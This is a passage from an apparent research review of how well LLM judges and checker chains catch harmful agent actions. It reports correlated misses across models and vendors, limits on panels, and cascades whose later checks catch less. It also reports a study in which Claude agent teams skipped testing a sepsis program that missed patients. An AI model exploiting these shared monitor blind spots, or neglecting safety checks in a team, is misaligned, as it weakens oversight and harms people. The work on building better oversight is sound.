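Two explanations could fit the invented example, in which LLM judges miss 80% of the hard actions. In the first, these actions are so ambiguous that any checker, human or machine, would miss 80% of them. In the second, a person would spot them at once, but every LLM has learned from its training data to trust a certain kind of document. Both explanations produce the same tables of verdicts, with 98 misses per judge and about 64 joint misses per 1,000 actions, so no statistic calculated from those tables can show which is correct.

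More judges would give a better estimate of θ for each action but would not solve this, because θ is only the share of a population that errs, whatever the reason. A flaw common to all LLMs is part of what makes a case hard for LLMs. To separate such a flaw from ambiguity, an evaluator needs information from outside the population, such as verdicts from people or rules, or an experiment that changes something about the judges or what they see.

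An operator who only wants to know whether a pair of checkers is good enough doesn't need to know whether their shared misses come from hard cases or a shared flaw. If two judges miss the same 5.2% of a set of harmful actions, their joint miss rate on that set is 5.2% either way.

How an operator can lower the rate depends on the cause. Some actions are hard because the checker lacks a fact. In the permission-checking study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, that fact was usually a limit the user had never stated, and replacing the model would not have supplied it. If the judges instead trust letterhead too much, they may still do so when given more documents, and a checker that ignores the letter is a better remedy.

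An operator can test a remedy by collecting the actions that both checkers missed, making one change and running the checkers on them again. LLM verdicts vary between runs, so the checkers would catch some of these actions the second time even without the change. The operator should therefore also rerun the checkers unchanged and count only the improvement beyond what that rerun shows.

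## How much a different model or vendor helps

If two sessions of one model share a flaw, the obvious remedy is to run the corroborator on a different model. That model may also differ in vendor and in ability at the task. Most studies compare pairs of existing models that differ in all these ways at once. One experiment instead kept the first agent fixed and changed only the second.

### Replacing one of two agents

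Bhardwaj and colleagues gave pairs of agents short retail and financial jobs, such as applying a refund policy or screening a customer against a watchlist. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B and handed its work to the second, which ran on the same model, on the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pair did 6,000 jobs. Fixed code, with no LLM judge, decided whether each agent had broken a hard rule. The team registered its hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting any of these results.

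| | Same model | Same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's failure rate | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Second agent's failure rate | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Both failed | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Both failed, as a share of jobs where either failed | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| First agent's failures that the second avoided | 8.0% | 2.8% | 12.7% |
| Phi | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
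| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

The two copies of Mistral Small both failed on 36.3% of jobs, compared with the 14.6% expected if they had failed independently. Either replacement model considerably weakened the association between failures. The odds ratios for the two replacements do not differ significantly, although the team had predicted that changing the vendor would weaken the association further.

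The two replacements rank in the opposite order on phi and the overlap (the fourth row) because of the distortion described earlier for agents with unequal failure rates. Ministral is a weaker model and failed alone on 757 jobs, compared with 225 for Gemma. It avoided only 2.8% of the first agent's failures, a smaller share than a second copy of Mistral Small did.

The handoff complicates all these figures because a bad result from the first agent could make the second fail even if the two shared no weakness. The team therefore ran two other arrangements in which the agents received the job separately and never saw each other's work. Copies of one model again failed together more than different models did.

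In one of these arrangements, three workers' results went to a vote, and only one worker's model changed between conditions. The other two always ran on Mistral Small and could not communicate with each other, yet on 83% to 85% of the jobs where at least one of them failed, both did. Copies of a model therefore share failures even when neither can pass a mistake to the other, although the handoff may have contributed to the 90%. The unchanged pair also served as a control. If something other than the model swap had caused the differences between conditions, the pair's figures should have changed too, but none of 15 comparisons showed a significant change.

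Changing the vendor made no significant difference in the voting arrangement either. In the third arrangement, which had two parallel branches, the odds ratio fell further, but the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. The experiment used only one replacement model from each vendor, which is too few to establish whether vendors matter in general.

It also can't separate the effect of a model's identity from the effect of its ability, which would require two different models with the same failure rate. Both agents were doing tasks rather than deciding whether to approve another agent's actions. The closest evidence on checking is the medical-image study by Jin and colleagues, where models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. Using any other model as the corroborator avoids that particular problem.

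### Pairs from the same company and from different ones

Larger surveys of models also find a small vendor effect. Kim and colleagues used regression to find what predicts whether two models give the same wrong answer when both err. On the HELM leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer in 60% of such cases. Coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13.

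On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. In the same study, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the company effect there was not significant.

Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

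Two newer studies measured error correlation directly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions with known answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true. It compared families using *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

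| Study and test | Measure | Same company or family | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Same wrong answer when both err | 62% | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer when both err | 46% | 40% |
| Chen, mixed questions | Error correlation | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
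| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | Error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The figures from Kim and colleagues are regression estimates for models of average accuracy. In every row, the association is weaker between models from different companies or families, but most of it remains. The largest drop, from 0.36 to 0.26, was no longer significant when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size. Yang's result for agent actions fits this pattern, since the DeepSeek judge overlapped with the Anthropic and OpenAI judges about as much as those judges did with one another.

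*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also found dependence between models with no common lineage. It found more dependent pairs among closed-weight models and fewer between open- and closed-weight ones, so it may be worth trying an open-weight checker for a closed-weight agent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations in forecasting: 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Some of this is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. A high correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that the models share a flaw.

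### Similarity as a better guide than the vendor

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA, their accuracy-adjusted measure of similarity, to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes were. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so the team doesn't think difficulty explains the trend.

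Models also tend to give higher marks to models that resemble them. In the same study, nine judge models marked free-text answers by 39 models without an answer key. All nine favored models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for the accuracy of the model being marked (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen 41%.

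These results are correlations. Showing that similarity causes lenient marking would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem. Still, a similarity check would expose a pair like text-unicorn and Palmyra.

### A second review by another model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from the earlier test of fresh sessions, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was both writer and reviewer. It added reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 900 sessions.

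As a single reviewer, GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, did not score significantly higher than Claude, the original model. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.1% when it saw only the artifact, and Claude had 28.6% in a fresh session.

Pairs of reviews differed more than single reviews did. In the main comparison, a Claude review found 56 of 150 errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 found by both. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). Adding GPT-5.4 to the first Claude review therefore caught 29 more errors, whereas adding a second Claude review caught 8 more. The 14-point difference between the pairs has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0 points.

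On the 29 artifacts with complete data, the mixed pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 found 82 of 145 errors, and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. This gain of 4 percentage points could easily be chance (95% interval −2 to 10). Much of the mixed pair's lead over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from combining different models.

The size of the lead also depends on which sessions Song paired. Three Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all possible combinations, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, while pairs of Claude runs found 30% to 43%. Nobody checked by hand whether the program that matched findings to planted errors treated the two models' writing styles equally.

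Even the mixed pair missed more of the same errors than independent reviewers would. Both reviewers missed the same 65 errors, compared with 54 predicted from their separate miss rates. Claude did better on code (F1 of 41% against 30% for GPT-5.4 with the artifact only), and GPT-5.4 did better on technical documents (41% against 24%). Song did not test these differences for significance.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* gives stronger support for choosing a different model, and its measure is closer to what a corroborator does. It measures how much more accurate the answers a checker accepts are than the solver's answers overall. Across nine sets of problems, this gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked another model from the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family.

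More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own families, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Self-checking brought only a small gain, possibly because reasoning models already check their work as they solve problems. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, which leaves less for another check by the same model to find.

However, some of these families come from the same vendor. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as different families, as do the base and post-trained versions of one model. The result therefore supports changing the model but provides little evidence about changing the vendor.

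### Judges with a different design

A bigger change is to use a different kind of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two *decision models*, Jev and Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. It compared each with low-cost LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgements that people had also made, such as rating an essay's grammar.

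The team took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings and checked whether the three LLM judges made the same mistakes. The judges repeated Jev's wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. They repeated Decider's wrong rating in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%. When the team used a more expensive model from each vendor, the rates were 94.8% for Jev and 79.8% for Decider.

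The team simulated a two-stage system in which a decision model kept the cases it was sure of and passed the rest to an LLM judge. Such a system can beat the LLM judge only on cases where the decision model alone is right. Starting with Jev saved money, but with the low-cost judges it never improved accuracy by more than 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the team chose the cut-off with hindsight.

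"Error" has a looser meaning here than approving a fraudulent payment. The judges may have shared a stricter standard than the human raters, and in the sets with several raters, people had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. But the judges also repeated confident errors on cases where the raters were unanimous. Shared training signals may be another cause, since Decider is a version of a Qwen model and its training code used an OpenAI model to label some examples.

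A model trained on labelled examples of the task may share fewer errors with an LLM than another LLM would. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), LLMs and a much smaller language model, RoBERTa, sorted texts into categories. On one task, pairs of LLMs shared 52% of the errors that either made, against 13% expected by chance. RoBERTa, which was trained on labelled texts, shared 24% and 27% of errors with the LLMs on two tasks, still about twice the chance level. The paper attributes the difference to RoBERTa relying more on those labels and less on prior assumptions about each category.

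For an invoice agent, the equivalent would be a small classifier trained on the company's own confirmed and rejected payments. None of these studies tested such a classifier on agent actions.

### When a weaker outsider does worse

Lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer joint misses. Gorbett and colleagues counted how often two probes both classified a false statement as true. With one type of probe, this happened for 9.8% of false statements when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With the other type, it happened for 8.4% within a family and 8.9% across families. Using different families therefore made no clear difference. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

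A corroborator with a lower phi can still raise the joint miss rate if it is less accurate, because its higher miss rate can add more to the independence product in the earlier formula than the lower phi takes away. The next table uses the correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 with invented miss rates, and assumes the originator misses 10% of harmful actions.

| Corroborator | Its miss rate | Phi with the originator | Both miss | Originator's misses it catches |
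|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| Different family, less accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 5.1% | 49% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% | 71% |

If two checkers are equally accurate, the one from outside the originator's model family is the better choice. Its advantage disappears once its miss rate reaches about 15%, and the more accurate checker from the originator's family performs better than both outside checkers. In practice, the correlation between the originator's and checker's errors would also change with accuracy, so the table can't replace a test of the actual pair.

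Several checkers from other vendors were weak in these studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an F1 of 24% to 27% in Song's experiment, below Claude's 28.6% in a fresh session. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 could not reliably find errors in solutions by stronger models from other vendors. Ministral came from the originator's vendor, but it shows the same disadvantage of choosing a weaker model.

An outside reviewer can also add false alarms. Song's program classified 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false positives as caused by gaps in what they knew. In 136 of these, the reviewer said a tool or feature specific to Claude did not exist. A corroborator from another vendor could similarly reject a legitimate command because the command is new to it, so it may need documentation for the agent's tools.

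### Whether the older results hold for current models

Many of the models in these surveys are now old. Kim and colleagues' data go up to about Llama 3.2, Goel and colleagues used judges of the same generation, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' main experiment used small models that failed more than a third of the time. The studies from 2026 suggest that the main finding still holds, since Chen's models, the judges in the rubric study and Yang's judges all shared many errors across vendors.

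The newest evidence is *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), which tested ten agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and two Chinese developers on 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each built on the code left by the last. The models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed on the same 16% of chains and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If the agents failed independently, fewer than one chain of each kind would be expected. Stronger models completed the same requests as weaker ones, plus some more.

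That pattern looks more like difficulty shared across vendors than a flaw particular to one. A model wrote the requests from the developers' tests, so some may have been less clear than others, although models from three families had to accept each one before it entered the benchmark.

In a separate test by Cuadron and Gupta, five models judged finished code without knowing who had written it and were right 53% of the time. At that accuracy, it matters little which company supplies the reviewer. An outside test result helped more. Telling the coding model after each failed request only that verification had failed, and giving it one chance to repair the code, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

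It is less certain that errors are still becoming more alike as models improve. Kim et al. and Goel et al. compared more and less accurate models on the same benchmarks but did not follow successive generations. In the rubric study, the more expensive models repeated the decision models' confident errors slightly less often than the cheaper ones. None of these studies reports how much the joint miss rate falls when current models judge harmful agent actions and an operator replaces a second session of the same model with a different, equally accurate model.

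## Adding more checkers

If one judge misses too many fraudulent payments, the company can add more judges, but it must then decide how to combine their verdicts. In a *panel*, the judges vote and the harness follows the majority. In a *chain*, every checker must approve the payment, so any one of them can block it. If three of five judges approve the forged invoice, a panel lets the payment through and a chain blocks it. If two of the five wrongly reject a genuine invoice, a panel still pays it because the other three approve, but a chain blocks the payment.

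Running the checkers at the same time or one after another gives the same result, as long as none sees another's verdict. Correlation limits both arrangements, but in different ways.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Each judge gets a 1 for every case it judges wrongly and a 0 for every case it judges correctly. Averaging these scores across judges gives the fraction that were wrong on each case. This fraction stays fairly close to the judges' usual error rate if they fail independently, but swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 if they fail together. Its variance across cases measures this swing.

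For n independent judges with the same variance v, the variance of the average is v ÷ n. For k judges whose errors have a mean pairwise correlation of phi, it is

v × (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi) ÷ k

The *effective number of votes* is the value of n that makes the two equal:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi)

As k grows, this approaches 1 ÷ mean phi, a ceiling that no number of similarly correlated judges can pass:

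| Judges on the panel | Effective votes, mean phi 0.1 | Effective votes, mean phi 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 7.80 | 2.44 |
| No limit | 10.00 | 2.56 |

The last column uses 0.391, the mean phi that Kohli measured among nine judges. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that correlation, five judges provide about 90% as much independence as nine.

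### Nine judges and thirty-two

Kohli's judges worked on three sets of 1,000 questions. In two of the sets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely of two explanations. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three collections with 32 newer models from ten developers, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

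| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, Kohli's 9 judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, Li and colleagues' 32 judges | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Accuracy of Kohli's panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of Kohli's best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

In both studies, a large panel is worth about two independent votes. The larger panel scores slightly lower on all three sets. Its scores imply a mean phi of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's judges. The newer models may make mistakes that are more alike, but the panels differ in too many ways to be sure.

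Kohli's panel never clearly beat its best member, and on two of the sets it did much worse. But an operator needs labelled cases to identify the best judge. On MNLI the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel's 72.0% was still better than picking a judge at random. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by other standard methods that gave stable results, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

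Unanimous agreement among checkers is weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges agreed on the answers to 319 MNLI questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had made errors independently, the expected rate would have been about 0.02%. *JuryProbe* (2026), which studies panels that check factual claims, therefore sends high-risk approvals to a further check against evidence, even when the panel agrees.

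People often disagree about the answers to these language tasks, but that doesn't fully explain the results. On the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On a fourth test, where judges chose the better of two responses, the panel was worth 1.99. Neither study tested harmful agent actions, but the phi of 0.43 between two of Yang's judges is in the same range.

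Li and colleagues, unlike Kohli, argue that a panel's effective size depends on its purpose. Their 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people at reproducing the spread of human opinion, such as a 60/40 split between two answers. The same judges were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people when the aim was varied errors. A corroborator's verdict is either right or wrong, so the lower figure of about two is the relevant one here.

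Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate models don't make the best panel. They scored every possible panel of five or seven models on the three language sets and on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight comparisons, replacing one or two members of the panel of top scorers improved both its accuracy and its variety of errors. The swaps that most increased variety removed models ranked 1st to 6th and added models ranked 15th to 32nd, and still raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so the gains could be smaller on new questions.

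### Why the voting rule matters

The effective number of votes doesn't determine how many harmful actions a panel approves. In this invented example, three judges each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful actions, and every pair of judges shares 20 misses. In the first case, all three judges miss the same 20 actions. In the second, each pair shares a different 20.

| | Same 20 fool all three | A different 20 for each pair |
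|---|---|---|
| Phi for each pair | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Effective votes | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Misses if the majority decides | 20 | 60 |
| Misses if all three must approve | 20 | 0 |

For two checkers, the miss rates and phi determine the joint miss rate exactly. Chen proved that panels of three or more can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often every member fails. When 67 models answered 330 competition mathematics problems, all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those 17 problems. An evaluator with three or more checkers should therefore count the actions that get past the whole arrangement, instead of estimating the number from pairs.

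Panels with an even number of judges also need a rule for ties. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four judges assessed agents' conversations and split two to two on 27% of them. Counting ties as acceptances exaggerated the difference between two agents on retail tasks by 8.3 percentage points, while counting them as rejections left an error of 0.5 points. For a payment or deletion, the safer rule is to treat a tie as a rejection or refer the decision to a person.

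The program that counts the votes can fail as well. If it fails with probability v, and the judges' majority is wrong with probability m, the panel fails with probability

v + (1 − v) × m

More judges can lower m but not v. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to three models reading hazard statements from a chemicals database. On substances with several statements, the strongest model failed in none of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70. It protected against the weakest model's errors but did not clearly beat the strongest model. The test covered only nine substances. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a vote counter failing 5% of the time would erase most of the panel's advantage over the middle model. In an approval system, an equivalent failure would be a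 harness reading a garbled reply as "approve".

### Panels that judge infrastructure changes

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tests panels of models on proposed changes to databases, access permissions and server clusters. Two, four or seven models judge each change, depending on its risk, and each model has a role such as security auditor or backup reviewer. Approvals must reach a weighted threshold, and certain specialists can block a risky change alone.

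| Arrangement | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent checks itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel on a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| Mixed panel without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

A panel of copies of one model did no better than one agent checking its own work. A panel of different models with specialist roles approved unsafe changes in only about two of 600 trials (0.3%), which covered 120 unsafe changes. However, the single-model panel ran on a small, fast model, while the mixed panel could also use two frontier models, so part of the difference may come from ability. He and Yu also generated the changes from templates, and the hazards closely match the specialists' roles. For example, one template deletes the only usable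 backup, and one specialist's role is to look for that.

In a simulation, He and Yu then made the judges' failures increasingly correlated. The full panel approved 0.1% of unsafe changes at a correlation of 0, 0.8% at 0.5 and 8.4% at 1.

Adding a different kind of checker also helped in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026). Ghafouri planted errors such as tenfold overdoses and skipped laboratory checks in 416 records of agents working with patient files. LLM judges together with a rule-based checker that could read the full patient record detected 97% of the errors. But Ghafouri had used the same rule-based checker to select the correct records, so that checker could not raise false alarms on them.

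### Chains and the errors that survive them

In a chain, a harmful action gets through only if every checker misses it. People usually calculate the chance of that by multiplying the checkers' miss rates, as in the argument for a second check. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses this calculation in terms of odds. If a check accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. Acceptance by five such checks would multiply the odds by more than 400.

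That assumes the fifth check is as likely to catch an error as the first. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) drops this assumption and gives each of the originator's errors its own probability of being accepted, much like case difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model. A crude forgery might have a 5% chance of passing each check, and a careful one 90%. The first check removes most of the crude forgeries, so careful ones make up a larger share of what reaches the second, and a still larger share of what reaches the third. The errors that remain after each check are therefore more likely, on average, to pass the next one.

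In Han's main example, a check accepts 30% of errors on average, and two checks' verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. Han describes the spread of acceptance chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. With average acceptance a and correlation r, the chance that the next check accepts an error that has already passed j checks is then

(a × (1 − r) + j × r) ÷ (1 − r + j × r)

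For the first check, j is 0 and the chance is 30%. For the second, the chance is (0.21 + 0.3) ÷ (0.7 + 0.3) = 51%. The table starts with 1,000 wrong proposals and 1,000 correct ones (a prior of 0.5) and assumes for now that the checks never reject a correct proposal.

| Check | Chance that it accepts a surviving error | Errors left, model | Errors left, independence | Wrong share of approvals, model | Wrong share of approvals, independence |
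|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 300 | 300 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2nd | 51% | 153 | 90 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 3rd | 62% | 95 | 27 | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| 4th | 69% | 66 | 8 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| 5th | 74% | 49 | 2 | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| 10th | 86% | 18 | 0.006 | 1.8% | 0.0006% |

After five checks, 4.7% of approvals are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent. Real agents rarely get half their proposals wrong, and with fewer wrong proposals both percentages would be lower. But the five checks would still let through about 20 times as many errors as independent checks would.

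The fifth check catches only a quarter of the errors that reach it, although it would catch 70% of a fresh set. At that point, a different kind of checker can be more useful, even if it is weaker overall. If one judge has left 300 errors, adding a similar judge leaves 153, while adding an unrelated checker that misses half of all errors leaves 150. After five judges, 49 errors remain. A sixth judge would cut them to 38, and the unrelated checker would cut them to about 25. When the correlation is high, Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding more of the same checks.

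### Errors that no checker catches

In the table, every error has some chance of being caught, so enough checks would catch nearly all of them. But some errors may pass every check of a given kind. If the forged invoice is consistent with everything the judges can see, a hundred similar judges will approve it.

If a share s of the originator's errors gets past every checker, the chain's miss rate can't fall below s. If s is 10% and half of all proposals are wrong, at least 9% of approvals are wrong however long the chain is (100 errors among 1,100 approvals for every 2,000 proposals). Lowering the checkers' average miss rate doesn't change this limit if they only get better at catching errors that the chain would have caught anyway.

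An operator can estimate the correlation from two verdicts on each of many errors. Estimating the limit takes more verdicts per error, because the operator has to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that nearly always do. Han simulated one set of data in which 10% of errors always passed and another in which the same 10% passed 97% of the time. The two sets looked almost the same with five verdicts per error and became clearly distinct only with 50.

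All of Han's tests use synthetic data. In one, Han generated verdicts from the model, fitted the model to eight verdicts per error and predicted that 95.4% of answers approved by five checks would be correct. The true figure was 95.3%. This shows that the method gives the right numbers if checkers behave as the model assumes, but it provides no evidence that real checkers do. Han knew of no measurement of this correlation for a real originator and its checkers.

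The 4.7% therefore shouldn't be used as a forecast for any actual system. It is more certain that each further check adds less evidence than the one before. Han proves this for all cases where some errors are more likely to be accepted than others and the checks otherwise decide independently.

### When more checks do harm

Real checkers also reject correct proposals, and in a chain one rejection is enough. Han's second example keeps the same errors but lets each check accept only 67% of correct proposals on average. Some correct proposals are likelier to pass than others, but few are almost certain to. Starting again from 1,000 of each kind, the model gives:

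| Number of checks | Correct proposals approved | Wrong proposals approved | Correct share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 300 | 69% |
| 5 | 181 | 49 | 79% |
| 10 | 55 | 18 | 75% |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 62% |

The share of accepted proposals that are correct peaks at five checks and then declines. From the sixth check on, each check accepts a larger share of the remaining wrong proposals than of the remaining correct ones (78% against 76% at the sixth). If the checks failed independently, the share of accepted proposals that are correct would rise steadily towards 100%.

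Whether this decline matters depends on what the agent does after a refusal. If it gives up, each extra check still reduces the number of wrong actions that run, but also blocks more correct proposals, and five checks already block 82% of those. If the agent keeps making new proposals until one passes, every task ends with an approved action, so the last column has the relevant figures. With 20 checks, 38% of approved actions would be wrong.

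A check that rejects a third of correct proposals is much worse than those in current coding agents. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, and at rates like that the decline would begin only after an operator had added many more checkers, if they ever added that many. Long chains are riskier when the checkers tend to reject anything unfamiliar, such as a judge that blocks a legitimate tool because it doesn't recognise it.

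### Checkers who leave it to one another

So far, we have assumed that each checker works equally hard however many others there are. People often work less hard when others share the task, as the social loafing in the nurse trial showed. Psychologists use a related term, *diffusion of responsibility*, for the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tendency in AI agents by giving a task either to one agent or to a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below a limit that made that catch rate impossible, so they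 had to choose between safety and cost.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases, with a gap of 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behavior alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another task.

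Another model then read the transcripts. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had found it. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work. The next table shows the improvement over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the five models. The last column shows the improvement that remains after adjusting for whether anyone tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix.

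| Arrangement | Improvement, percentage points | Left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the difference between one agent and a team. This is a statistical association, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7.

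The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. It didn't make the agents test more, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious. Only the two together worked reliably across models, and they closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

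Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. In each case, work could not proceed without the reviewer's approval. They also repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions consistently brought the teams back to the level of a single agent, and neither did telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety.

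For a chain of corroborators, this suggests making one checker responsible for the whole action, with authority to stop it, before adding checkers that each look at a part. The study covers only Claude models, and its reviewers approved pieces of software. It did not test whether a judge examines a payment less carefully when told that four others will examine it too.

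## Bounding the chance that both fail

A test on labelled actions estimates the joint miss rate, which is how often every checker misses the same harmful action, but the estimate varies from sample to sample. Before letting agents pay invoices unattended, an operator may want an *upper limit* that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. How low that limit can be depends on what the operator has measured and is willing to assume.

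### Limits from the separate miss rates

Every joint miss is also a miss by each checker. If the two checkers miss at rates p and q, then whatever the link between them,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ the smaller of p and q

Two of Yang's judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions. From those figures alone, the share that both missed could be anywhere from 0 to 10.5%. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that these classical limits can't be tightened without more information, because the judges could have missed entirely different actions or exactly the same ones. An operator who has only tested two checkers separately can therefore claim only the protection of the better one.

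He and Yu build this caution into their system for approving infrastructure changes. If two judges come from the same model family and there is no better evidence, the system assumes their failures are highly correlated, with a correlation as high as 1.

### Limits from counting joint misses

Running both checkers on the same harmful actions gives a much better limit. If the true joint miss rate is U, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n actions is (1 − U)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

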